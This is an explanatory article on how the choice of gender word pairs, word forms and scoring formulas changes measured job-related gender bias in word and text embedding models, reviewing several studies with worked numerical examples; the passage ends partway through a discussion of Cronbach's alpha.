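# How the choice of gender words changes measured job bias in embedding models

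## What is an embedding model, and how is its gender bias about jobs scored?

An embedding model turns text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines and hiring software use these vectors to match texts. The models learn from very large amounts of ordinary writing, and their vectors reflect patterns in that writing, so "nurse" may be closer to "woman" than to "man". Since 2016, researchers have measured this kind of gender bias by comparing the vector of a job title with the vectors of a female word and a male word. The result depends on which two words they choose. For the same job and model, replacing "woman" and "man" with "girl" and "boy" can make the score larger or smaller, or change which gender the job is closer to.

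### From words to vectors

A static word embedding is a table with one fixed vector for each word. The two best-known methods for making one are word2vec and GloVe. Both give two words similar vectors if they tend to appear among the same other words, whether or not they ever appear together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) uses a GloVe table built from about 840 billion words of web text. Each of its 2.2 million entries has a vector of 300 numbers, computed from counts of neighbouring words. The table is case-sensitive, so "Manager" and "manager" have separate vectors.

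A text embedding model computes a new vector for each input, which can be any length from one word to a whole document. A word's effect on that vector depends on the words around it. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) notes that this is why tests of context-sensitive models use templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot for the tested word, such as "This is a ___".

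Social scientists still use static embeddings, applying embedding tests to trace stereotypes through historical texts, clinical notes and court records (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*). Commercial systems use text embedding models for matching. According to *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), job recommendation software places a CV and a job advertisement in the same vector space and ranks the candidates or jobs by how close the two are.

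The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Many researchers first normalise every vector, which means rescaling it to length 1, so that the cosine equals the dot product.

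In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) measured a similarity of 0.77 between "man" and "woman" in a word2vec embedding of Google News articles. The average for words drawn at random was 0.13. Each word is the other's nearest neighbour. They differ in gender but are alike in nearly everything else, so any test that contrasts them measures a small difference between two very similar vectors.

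Raw similarity scores can't be compared directly across models. Ono and colleagues found that the average similarity between random vectors was 0.192 in GloVe and 0.997 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A similarity of 0.9 would therefore be unusually high in GloVe but unusually low in GPT-2. Models suited to hiring software have the same problem to a lesser degree. When Yadav compared biographies of men and women in the same profession, the average similarity was 0.78 in one model of the E5 family and 0.38 in another model, LaBSE. Yadav warns that baseline levels differ between model families for reasons unrelated to bias.

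### The score for one job

Scoring jobs in this way goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which ranked occupations in the Google News embedding by whether each lay nearer to "she" or to "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end. The ranking agreed moderately well with the stereotypes that crowd workers in the United States reported (a rank correlation of 0.51).

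Their reasoning was that closeness to a female word proves nothing by itself. "Nurse" is close to "woman", but it is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to people. What suggests bias is that the two distances are unequal. Hence the subtraction that almost every later test contains:

bias score = cos(job, female word) − cos(job, male word)

A positive score means the job is closer to the female word, and a negative score means it is closer to the male word. The two words together are called the gender pair. Some researchers, including Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, put the male word first, which reverses the sign. Flipping the sign of their scores puts all results on the same scale.

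Take an invented case, the job "manager" in a single model:

| Gender pair | Similarity to female word | Similarity to male word | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (woman, man) | 0.41 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| (girl, boy) | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 |

Both rows use the same model and the same vector for "manager", yet the job scores as male in the first row and female in the second. Such a change of sign is called a reversal. "Manager" is closer to both of the adult words than to either of the words for children, which seems sensible, but the score leaves this out because it is only the difference between two similarities. A tester who averaged the two rows would get exactly zero and might report that the model is neutral.

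Zhang and colleagues scored 48,088 common words in the Google News embedding against ten gender pairs. The scores averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.053, so a score of 0.02 in either direction would be unremarkable for any word in that embedding. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) found reversals in several of the nine models it scored with these same two pairs.

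"Bias" here means an association between vectors. Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" for any prior information, call a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from aspects of culture that lead to harmful behaviour, and call the actions that people or machines take because of it "prejudiced". The distinction matters for jobs because an association can be accurate. In their GloVe embedding, the gender scores of 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. A female score for "nurse" therefore fairly reflects who works as a nurse, but an employer would not want it in a tool that ranks applicants. Whether it does any harm there has to be tested separately. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) points out that researchers first used such tests to indicate bias in language and only later, by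 "a somewhat muddy logical journey", to predict it.

### Four ways to compute it

Write w for the vector of the job, f for the female word and m for the male word.

Direct bias and word association are two names for the score above. Bolukbasi and colleagues originally defined direct bias for a whole embedding. They took the differences between the words of ten gender pairs, extracted the main direction that these differences share (their first principal component), and averaged the absolute cosine between that direction and each word on a list of words that ought to be neutral. For 327 occupations the average was 0.08. Because of the absolute value, that figure shows how strongly jobs lean without showing which way. Later researchers mostly use a version for one word and one pair, w · (f − m), with all vectors normalised. Word association comes from Caliskan and colleagues and is the average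 cosine with a set of female words minus the average cosine with a set of male words. If each set has a single member, the two coincide:

cos(w, f) − cos(w, m) = w · f − w · m = w · (f − m)

The relational inner product association, or RIPA, is the proposal of Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. For one pair it is

RIPA = w · (f − m) / ‖f − m‖

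RIPA makes two changes. It keeps the vectors' original lengths, because Ethayarajh and colleagues hold that length carries information (it grows with the frequency of the word in the training text). It also divides by the length of the difference between the gender words, so that a pair does not produce large scores just because its two words lie far apart. If all vectors had length 1, a similarity of 0.77 between "woman" and "man" would give a difference vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.77), or about 0.68, and the invented score of −0.02 for "manager" would become −0.03. Dividing by a positive number cannot change a score's sign, so if RIPA and direct bias disagree about the direction of a job's bias, the cause must be that the raw vectors of the female and male words differ in length.

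RIPA also has a reading in terms of the training text. For a common variant of word2vec, and on the idealised assumption that the vectors reproduce the statistics of the text perfectly, it is a multiple of

log [ p(job | female word) / p(job | male word) ]

so it grows with how much more often the job title turns up near the female word than near the male one. Real embeddings reproduce those statistics only roughly.

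The neighbourhood measure came out of a repair that did not hold. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined embeddings that other researchers had "debiased", which meant altering the vectors so that words like "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she" or "he". In one of these embeddings they took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender lean before the repair and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters. The clusters still matched the old genders with an accuracy of 92.5%. "Nurse" had lost its tie to female words but still sat among "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed to judge a word by its neighbours. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the tester labels each of some 26,000 supposedly neutral words as female-leaning or male-leaning by its direct bias, finds the 100 of them that are nearest to the job, and computes

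(number of female-leaning neighbours − number of male-leaning neighbours) / 100

A job with 40 female-leaning and 60 male-leaning neighbours scores −0.20. The gender pair affects only these labels, so if the tester changes the pair, the job keeps the same 100 neighbours, but some of their labels may change.

Zhang and colleagues compared the directions of bias that different measures gave to 320 professions when the gender pair stayed the same. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Direct bias and RIPA agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.83. The neighbourhood measure agreed with either of them at only about 0.5, as one might expect, since its formula uses different words.

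The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares groups of words. Caliskan and colleagues modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people pair concepts. The tester picks two sets of target words of equal size, say X = {nurse, teacher, librarian} and Y = {programmer, engineer, scientist}, and two sets of attribute words, say A = {woman, female} and B = {man, male}. Each target word w gets its word-association score, s(w) for short. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size puts the gap on a standard scale:

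d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A permutation test for significance pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger statistic than the original sets. Six target words allow only 20 splits, while the 16 in the gender tests of Caliskan and colleagues allow 12,870. Their test of male and female names against words for career and family gave an effect size of 1.81, where the maximum is 2.

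A significant WEAT result means that one group is more associated with A relative to B than the other group is, but it leaves open what either group is associated with by itself, as Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) explain in *ML-EAT*. In an invented example, the three words in X score +0.06, +0.03 and +0.03, and the three in Y score −0.03, −0.04 and −0.05. The effect size is about 1.9, and no other split gives a larger statistic. Adding 0.10 to all six scores makes every job lean female, including "engineer", but doesn't change the effect size or the p-value.

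Small word sets cause a different problem. If X and Y hold one word each, the standard deviation is half the absolute gap between the two scores, so the effect size is always +2 or −2, however small the gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "dog" and "cat" with the attribute words "womanly" and "manly", where a difference of 0.001 produces an effect size of 2.0. The plain bias score is therefore a better measure for a single job and a single gender pair.

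The Sentence Encoder Association Test adapts WEAT to text embedding models by placing its words in template sentences. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applies this test to a model for matching jobs and skills and to a general-purpose model, and finds significant associations between gender and occupation in both. The paper also cautions that a non-significant result means only that the test did not detect bias, not that the model has none, which is true of every test of this kind.

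### What the tester decides beforehand

None of these formulas produces a number until the tester has settled several things, and few of them have an obviously right answer.

- The gender words. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored jobs with (she, he) because both words are frequent and have few other senses, whereas "man" can also mean mankind. For their gender direction they used ten pairs, which range from (woman, man) to (Mary, John). Du and colleagues collected 23 pairs from two earlier papers.
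- The job words. The occupation list of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which many later studies reuse, includes "socialite", "warrior" and "protege" alongside "nurse" and "architect".
- The form of the job word. With direct bias and the pair (she, he), Zhang and colleagues found that "surgeon" is male and "surgeons" is female.
- The text around the word. This arises only with models that take context into account. Testers can enter the bare word, use a template, or do as Ono and colleagues did and average the word's vector over up to 20 sentences from Wikipedia. Some models also expect a label before each input: Yadav put "passage:" in front of every biography for the E5 models, and for a different benchmark marked some inputs with "query:" instead.
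- The formula, with its own settings, such as the number of neighbours or whether to normalise the vectors.
- The model. For a static embedding this covers the training text, the algorithm and even the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting point of training. Du and colleagues trained 32 copies of each embedding that differed in nothing but the seed, in order to see how far the scores would move.

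Zhang and colleagues scored the word "professor" in one embedding using every combination of ten gender pairs, four forms of the word (singular, plural, capitalised and all capitals) and three distinct formulas. This produced 120 scores for one job, and they did not all show a bias toward the same gender.

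## What happens in text embedding models when "woman" and "man" become "girl" and "boy"?

The 120 scores for "professor" came from a static embedding. For text embedding models, the main evidence is a 2024 study by Rakivnenko and colleagues, who scored the same jobs with (woman, man) and (girl, boy) in nine models. Most jobs leaned toward the same gender with both pairs. In most of the models, though, some jobs reversed, and in Cohere's model a fairly large number did. The study gives good reason to distrust a score from a single pair, but it provides little information on how often reversals happen or how large they are.

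### Nine models and two gender pairs

Rakivnenko and colleagues took their words from a dataset released with BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. They list 58 jobs, from "accountant" to "writer", and call them semantically neutral, meaning that the job's definition doesn't tie it to one gender. The jobs aren't a random sample, and some were already known to produce extreme scores in an older embedding. The list includes all six titles quoted earlier from the two ends of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ranking ("homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist", "maestro", "skipper" and "protege").

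Each job received two scores in each model, one for each pair of gender words. Positive scores are on the female side. The table gives the results as Rakivnenko and colleagues describe them. All figures are approximate, and a dash means that they give no figure or statement.

| Model | Most female jobs | Most male jobs | Range of scores | Do the two pairs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 v1-embed | nurse, nanny, housekeeper | captain, maestro, mechanic | −0.02 to 0.03 | For most jobs, but not for writer, manager, cleaner and some others |
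| Amazon Titan v1 | secretary, hairdresser, nurse | maestro, manager, captain | −0.10 to 0.15 | – |
| BGE-large-zh v1.5 | sheriff, hairdresser, nurse, cleaner | boss, CEO, manager | – | "Boss" is strongly male with both |
| Cohere embed-english v3.0 | homemaker, nurse, housekeeper | captain, manager, skipper | up to 0.20 | Not for a fairly large number of jobs, among them cleaner, accountant and lawyer |
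| BERT-large (Google) | broadcaster, interior designer, bookkeeper | protégé, mechanic, tailor | down to −0.20 | Most jobs are male with both |
| Llama-2-70b (Meta) | guidance counselor, construction worker, supervisor | none (lowest: boss, cook, baker) | above 0 to over 0.20 | Every job is female with both |
| OpenAI ada-002 | homemaker, socialite, nurse | manager | – | Not in some cases; most jobs are female |
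| Voyage-01 | socialite, secretary, nanny | mechanic, chief, skipper | −0.02 to 0.02 | For most jobs |
| msmarco-distilbert (TU Darmstadt) | nurse, housekeeper, socialite, receptionist, nanny | philosopher, janitor, magician | −0.20 to 0.50 | – |

"Nurse" is among the most female jobs in six of the nine models. "Manager" is among the most male in three, and has the lowest score of any job in OpenAI's model. "Captain" and "mechanic" are each near the male end in three models. These patterns fit familiar stereotypes, and because they recur in models from different developers, they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

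An auditor who tested only Amazon's or Cohere's model would call "manager" a clear example of male bias, but in AI21's model the job reverses, scoring male with one pair of gender words and female with the other. "Cleaner" reverses in both AI21's and Cohere's models and is one of the most female jobs in BGE. "CEO" is male in several models and female in ada-002 and Llama-2-70b. Since most jobs in ada-002 and all jobs in Llama-2-70b are female, the female score for "CEO" in those models may have little to do with the job itself.

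In Cohere's model, "cleaner", "accountant" and "lawyer" all reverse in the same way. Each is closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy". If the pairs disagreed at random, we would expect some jobs to be closer to "woman" and "boy" instead. Rakivnenko and colleagues mention no such job in this model, which suggests that changing the pair shifts many scores together. For AI21's model, they name the jobs that reverse but don't say which pair gives which direction.

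### How far to trust these scores

Rakivnenko and colleagues describe each score as a difference between the female and the male word but give no formula, so it is unclear whether they used cosine similarity and whether they entered bare words or sentences. They also quote an "aggregate" score for many jobs without defining it. It is presumably the sum or the average of the scores for the two pairs, and a sum would be twice as large. Either one hides reversals between the pairs, just as averaging did for the invented scores of "manager".

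A bigger gap is that the scores appear only as charts, with no table of values, count of reversals or estimate of uncertainty, so it is hard to say how much the reversals matter. For example, "manager" in AI21's model would count as one reversal whether it moved from −0.001 to +0.001 or from −0.02 to +0.02. In the first case, the sensible conclusion is that the model has no measurable lean for that job. The second change would cross most of the range of the model's scores.

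The uncertainty in this test comes from the choice of gender words, and two pairs are too few to measure it. Rerunning the test would not help, because a model gives practically the same vector each time it receives the same input. If two pairs give opposite directions for a job, the result shows that the direction depends on the pair, but not which pair is unusual or what (she, he) or (mother, father) would have given. Agreement between two pairs is also weak evidence, because a third might reverse the result.

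A significance test would help only if the tester chose the right unit of observation. Yadav, who audited six models for hiring software, first pooled every comparison between a man's and a woman's biography, up to about 290 million pairs for the largest profession. With this method, a difference of just 0.0046 between two models had a p-value of practically zero. But the pairs were not independent, since each biography appeared in thousands of them. Yadav then treated each of the 28 professions as one observation, and this changed which findings held up. Treating each job as one observation would also suit the two-pair test. Each job has one score for (woman, man) and one for (girl, boy), so the tester could check whether the second is systematically higher.

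#### Comparing one model with another

Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that some models are much more biased than others. Voyage's scores span about 0.04, while msmarco-distilbert's span about 0.7, roughly 17 times as much. They advise businesses to consider these differences when choosing a model.

That ranking is unreliable because the models' similarities have different scales. A model whose similarities all fall in a narrow band can only produce small differences, however consistent its stereotypes are. Suppose the bias scores of ordinary words have a standard deviation of 0.005 in model A and 0.20 in model B. A score of 0.02 for "nurse" in model A is four standard deviations from zero, while a score of 0.40 in model B is only two. The raw scores make B look 20 times as biased, but "nurse" stands out more in A. Rakivnenko and colleagues scored no ordinary words, so their results can't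 be converted to standard deviations in this way.

Yadav's audit has an example of how fragile such comparisons are. Two of the models had gone through knowledge distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another. In the smaller one, the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within a profession was 0.60, against 0.78 in the original model. Lower similarity means more bias on that benchmark. Yadav repeated the comparison after subtracting the average vector from every biography, and again after removing the main directions that the vectors share. The difference was unstable and sometimes changed sign. Yadav still concludes that distillation increased bias, based partly on a separate benchmark of stereotyped sentences, but does not treat the raw similarities as sufficient evidence.

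#### Models that do not belong in the test

Three of the nine models are odd choices for a test of English job titles. BGE-large-zh is a Chinese-language model, which may be why "sheriff" is one of its most female jobs. The other two, BERT-large and Llama-2-70b, are general language models. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words and Meta trained Llama to predict the next word, but neither company trained its model to place texts with similar meanings close together. A tester has to decide how to combine or select these models' internal vectors to get one vector for a job title, and Rakivnenko and colleagues do not report how they did this.

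Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, distinguishes 14 specialised embedding models from 5 general language models, and uses the vector of the final token for the latter. Before scoring any job, Uriot tests whether the model's gender direction separates words that are female by definition from words that are male by definition. The test uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen word from one group lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen word from the other. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Uriot found that when the AUC is below about 0.8, the direction does not capture gender well and any bias score built on it is unreliable.

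Llama-2-70b needed this kind of check because it scored "construction worker" as more female than "boss", "cook" or "baker", and scored no job as male. It may not be representing gender in these comparisons at all. Scoring some words that are not jobs would also have helped. If "table" and "Tuesday" came out female too, the result would reflect a general tendency of the model rather than how it associates jobs with gender.

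A smaller discrepancy is that "hairdresser" is among the most female jobs in both Amazon's model and BGE but is missing from the printed list of 58, so the list Rakivnenko and colleagues used must have been slightly different.

These faults do not invalidate the main finding. A reversal occurs within one model, so it does not depend on comparing scales across models, and AI21's, Cohere's and OpenAI's models are all genuine text embedding models. The number and size of the reversals remain uncertain.

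### What audits of newer models add

All nine models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the two-pair test on current models. Researchers have audited newer models for gender bias, but mostly by combining many gender words into one list. This makes the result depend less on any single word, but it also makes it impossible to see whether different words give different results.

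The closest successor is a 2025 study by Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*. They scored 100,000 common English words in five models. Their female list was "female", "woman", "girl", "hers", "sister", "she", "her" and "daughter", and their male list had eight counterparts. For each word they computed

effect size = (mean cosine with the female words − mean cosine with the male words) / standard deviation of all 16 cosines

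so "woman" and "girl" contribute to the same average. The table shows the percentage of words on the female side, starting with the most frequent words.

| Model | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 62 | 64 | 67 | 63 |
| BGE-M3 | 14 | 21 | 34 | 46 |
| Cohere embed-english v3.0 | 21 | 29 | 34 | 33 |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 31 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
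| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 14 |

The last figure for BGE-M3 is doubtful. It comes from a chart that puts 46% of the words on the female side and 54% on the male side, but a table in the same paper lists 53,631 female words and 46,369 male ones. Either the chart or the table seems to have the two values swapped, and the paper does not show which is correct.

These percentages affect how to interpret the scores of job titles, even though most of the words are not job titles. In Microsoft's model, 86% of common words are on the male side, so a male score for "accountant" is expected, and only an unusually strong one would indicate anything specific to accountants. In OpenAI's model, a female score is the usual result. Chuthamsatid and colleagues found the same effect in 622 technology industry words, which all five models place close to the names of companies such as Google, Amazon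 and Nvidia. OpenAI's model put 427 of them on the female side, while Microsoft's put 557 on the male side. Each model's split matches its lean for words in general, so the split is weak evidence that one model associates technology with women and the other with men.

The female lean in OpenAI's model also matches the earlier result for ada-002, an older OpenAI model that Rakivnenko and colleagues tested with different gender words. Both studies tested the same Cohere model, in which two thirds of common words are male when measured with the pooled list. This is compatible with the split that Rakivnenko and colleagues found for "cleaner", "accountant" and "lawyer", but the pooled list could not have revealed that split because it combines a job's closeness to "girl" and its closeness to "man" in one average.

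A pooled effect size can change a great deal with the make-up of the word list, even when all the pairs agree, because it divides the bias score by the standard deviation of the similarities. Suppose a job has similarities of 0.43 to "woman", 0.41 to "man", 0.30 to "girl" and 0.28 to "boy". Both pairs give a bias score of +0.02. The standard deviation of the four similarities is about 0.066, mainly because the job is closer to the words for adults, so the effect size is only 0.3. If the tester drops "girl" and "boy", the bias score stays at +0.02 but the effect size rises to 2.

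#### Job advertisements and job titles

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, used WEAT to test two newer models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. They compared 20 job postings written in "agentic" language (such as "competitive" and "decisive") with 20 written in "communal" language (such as "collaborative" and "supportive"). The job titles also differed, with "Regional Director" as an agentic title and "Patient Care Coordinator" as a communal one. In both models, the agentic postings were more strongly associated with male words, whether the input was the titles or the full descriptions. The effect sizes were all large, ranging from 1.01 to 1.45. For titles alone, they were 1.42 in Gemma-embedding and 1.45 in Qwen3-embedding.

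The gender words were again two lists of eight, taken from Caliskan and colleagues. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stress that they used these lists "rather than single-token placeholders". But they report no results for single words, so we can't tell whether (woman, man) or (girl, boy) alone would have given a similar figure. Their test also compares two groups of postings and doesn't show whether a single occupation is closer to the female or male words.

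They argue that because the agentic postings are closer to the male words, the communal postings must be closer to the female words than to the male ones. This does not follow, because a WEAT result does not show which gender's words each group is closer to. All 40 postings could be closer to the male words.

Even so, the study is good evidence that strong gender associations persist in newer models. Uriot also found that, among 19 models, those ranked higher on a standard leaderboard for embedding quality tended to have job, age and wealth associations that matched human stereotypes more closely, with a correlation of 0.79 between rank and strength of bias. His method does not show whether higher-ranked models are more consistent from one gender pair to another, because he too combines several pairs. He notes, however, that the difference between the female and male vectors varies from pair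 to pair.

Changing the words on the job side can matter as much as changing the gender words. *Unified Work Embeddings* includes two tests that use the same gendered sentences, such as "Boys are people." and "Here she is." One compares them with words for career and family, and the other with real job titles from engineering and the arts. These are the effect sizes for a general-purpose model, MPNet, and for the version that the researchers trained further on data about jobs and skills:

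| Model | Career and family words | Engineering and arts job titles |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| Version trained on job data | 0.39 | 1.57 |

An auditor who used only the career and family words would find a modest bias that the extra training didn't change. With real job titles, the bias is about three times as large before that training and grows with it. The job-title test is clearly more relevant to a tool that matches people to jobs, although it also uses only one set of gendered sentences.

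In some languages, job titles have masculine and feminine forms, so a tester can vary gender without a word pair such as "woman" and "man". In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025), researchers entered both forms of the same job title as search queries, had each model rank the same collection of job titles by closeness to each query, and measured how much the two rankings overlapped. In every model tested, the two forms produced different rankings and different match accuracy. MiniLM, which had the most stable rankings in the other languages, was noticeably less stable in German. A user of a job-matching tool could therefore get different results by typing one form of a title instead of the other.

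## How often does a different gender pair reverse the result?

The best count comes from Zhang and colleagues, who scored 320 jobs with ten gender pairs in a word2vec embedding. Their figures imply that swapping one pair for another reversed the direction of the measured bias for roughly a quarter of the jobs. Only about a quarter of the jobs kept the same direction with all ten pairs. Du and colleagues later reported that gender pairs mostly agree with each other. The two findings are compatible because Du and colleagues used a statistic that describes the average over many pairs, which can be steady even when individual pairs disagree.

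### Ten gender pairs and 320 jobs

Zhang and colleagues used the embedding trained on Google News articles and took the job titles and ten gender pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Three of the pairs are pronouns, such as (she, he), and two are relatives, (mother, father) and (daughter, son). The others are (woman, man), (girl, boy), (female, male), (gal, guy) and the names (Mary, John). Zhang and colleagues treated each pair as a human annotator who labels every job "female" or "male". They measured how well the ten annotators agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators.

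Suppose seven of the ten pairs label a job female and three label it male. There are 45 ways to pick two annotators out of ten. In 24 of them the two labels match (21 among the seven and 3 among the three), so the agreement for this job is 24/45, or 53%. The average of this share over all jobs is the observed agreement, P. The chance agreement, Pₑ, is what we would expect if the annotators labelled at random in the same overall proportions. Then

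κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The results were:

| Measure | Fleiss' kappa | Jobs that an average change of pair reverses (calculated) | Jobs with one direction under all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias | 0.45 | 23–28% | about a quarter |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 24–29% | about a quarter |
| Neighbourhood measure | 0.29 | 30–36% | under 15% |

The disagreement rates in the calculated column are not in the paper but follow from its kappas, because the rate equals (1 − κ)(1 − Pₑ). If half the labels are female, Pₑ is 0.5 and the rate for direct bias is 0.55 × 0.5, or 27.5%. If the labels split 70 to 30, Pₑ is 0.58 and the rate falls to 23%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the split, so the column gives a range.

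A direct count supports the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues had argued that RIPA should hardly change when (queen, king) replaces (woman, man), because the two pairs differ in roughly the same way. Zhang and colleagues made that replacement, and the measured bias changed direction for 91 of the 320 jobs, or 28%.

For direct bias, about three quarters of jobs reverse at least once, but that share is misleading on its own. A job counts even if only one pair out of ten gives the opposite direction, and adding more pairs can only raise the share. If the disagreement were spread evenly over these jobs, each would have about eight pairs in one direction and two in the other. (An eight-to-two split gives 16 disagreements in 45 comparisons, or 36%, and the overall disagreement rate of 27.5% divided by 75% is 37%.) The pairs also agree far more often than chance would predict. If each direction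 were a coin toss, only about 1 job in 500 would have the same direction for all ten pairs, compared with the roughly one quarter that do.

Different gender pairs give somewhat similar results, but not similar enough for a tester to rely on just one pair. For example, the RIPA score for "surgeon" is male with (she, he) and female with (woman, man), and both pairs are standard choices that few readers of an audit would question.

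#### How far the scores move

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often changing the gender pair moves a job's score by more than one standard deviation of common words' scores. It did so in 69% of changes for direct bias, 66% for RIPA and 71% for the neighbourhood measure. One standard deviation of the neighbourhood measure is 0.431, so the new pair must relabel at least 22 of a job's 100 neighbours to move the score that far.

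These percentages are surprisingly high. Two scores drawn independently from the same normal distribution differ by more than one standard deviation only 48% of the time. Read literally, the percentages mean that changing the gender pair moves a job's score by more than one standard deviation more often than replacing the job with an unrelated word would. This could be because job titles, which all describe people, have more widely spread scores than ordinary words, but the paper gives no standard deviation for jobs alone. I would put more weight on the figures for direction.

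### Capital letters and plurals

Changing only the form of a word can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues compared each gender pair with its capitalised form, for example (she, he) with (She, He). They then kept the gender pair fixed and changed the form of the job title, using the 230 jobs whose plural, capitalised and all-capitals forms are all in the embedding. The table shows the average agreement on direction (Cohen's kappa) over the ten gender pairs.

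| What changes | Direct bias | RIPA | Neighbourhood measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender words: "she" to "She" | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Job: "professor" to "professors" | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Job: "professor" to "Professor" | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Job: "professor" to "PROFESSOR" | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

On average, capitalising the gender words therefore changes the results about as much as choosing different words, but the effect varies widely between pairs. With direct bias, agreement between (she, he) and (She, He) is 0.65, while agreement between (gal, guy) and (Gal, Guy) is 0.03, hardly better than chance. This may be partly because "Guy" is also a man's first name.

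Changing the form of a job word also reverses the result in many cases, as with "surgeon" and "surgeons" earlier. Although the neighbourhood measure was the least stable of the three when the gender pair changed, it is the most stable when the form of the job word changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different forms of a word share many of their neighbours, which would explain this stability.

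This may be a fault in the measures. Zhang and colleagues argue that a measure of society's stereotype of surgeons should give similar scores for the singular and the plural, because the stereotype doesn't depend on the number of surgeons. The argument is stronger for plurals than for capitals. "Professor" often stands before a name, and words in all capitals are common in headlines, so their vectors come from different kinds of text. If capitalizing a word reverses the result, that could reflect a real difference in the training articles. Even so, an auditor who reports that a model associates surgeons with men rarely means only the lower-case word "surgeon".

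### Does the gender pair matter more than the formula?

With the gender pair fixed, the agreement between direct bias and RIPA is 0.83. With the formula fixed, the agreement among the ten gender pairs is only 0.45 or 0.42. If jobs were split evenly between the two directions of bias, switching between these formulas would reverse the result for 8 or 9 jobs in 100, while switching gender pairs would reverse it for 27 to 29. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of pair matters more than the difference between the formulas.

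That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the neighbourhood measure agreed with direct bias at only 0.48, so switching to it changes about as many directions as switching gender pairs. Second, the agreement between direct bias and RIPA averaged 0.83 but varied widely by pair. It was 0.96 for (female, male), but only 0.69 for (she, he) and 0.64 for (woman, man), the two lowest values. Testers probably use these two pairs most, so the formula matters more in practice than the average suggests.

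### Why another study found gender pairs consistent

Du and colleagues ranked the two choices in the opposite order. They trained 192 embeddings, running word2vec and GloVe with 32 random seeds each on three collections of text: Wikipedia articles and the Reddit forums r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and the same three formulas, and averaged the scores over the 32 seeds before comparing pairs or formulas.

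Most words and gender pairs were acceptably consistent across random seeds, although rare words were less so. Singular pairs such as (girl, boy) were usually more consistent than plural ones such as (girls, boys). Results were also mostly consistent across the 23 gender pairs, but not across the three formulas.

#### What Cronbach's alpha measures

For the gender pairs, Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, warn that anyone who borrows such a statistic has to decide what will stand in for the people who take the test. Here the scored words take the place of the people, and the gender pairs take the place of the questions. With k gender pairs,

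α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the k variances / variance of the summed scores)

Each of the k variances is the variance of one pair's scores across the words, and a word's summed score is the total of its k bias scores. Alpha is 0 when the pairs' scores are uncorrelated, because the variance of the sum then equals the sum of the variances. It approaches 1 when the scores rise and fall together from word to word, which makes the sum vary much more. By convention, an alpha of 0.7 or more is acceptable, and most of the alphas for the 23 pairs reached that level.

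An alpha of 0.7 can nevertheless coexist with frequent reversals, for two reasons. One is that alpha doesn't change when all the scores for one pair move up or down together. Here is an invented example:

| Job | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Clerk | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Manager | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Mechanic | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Every score for pair B is 0.03 higher than the score for pair A. The variances are the same and the correlation is perfect, so alpha is 1, but the results for "clerk" and "manager" both reverse.

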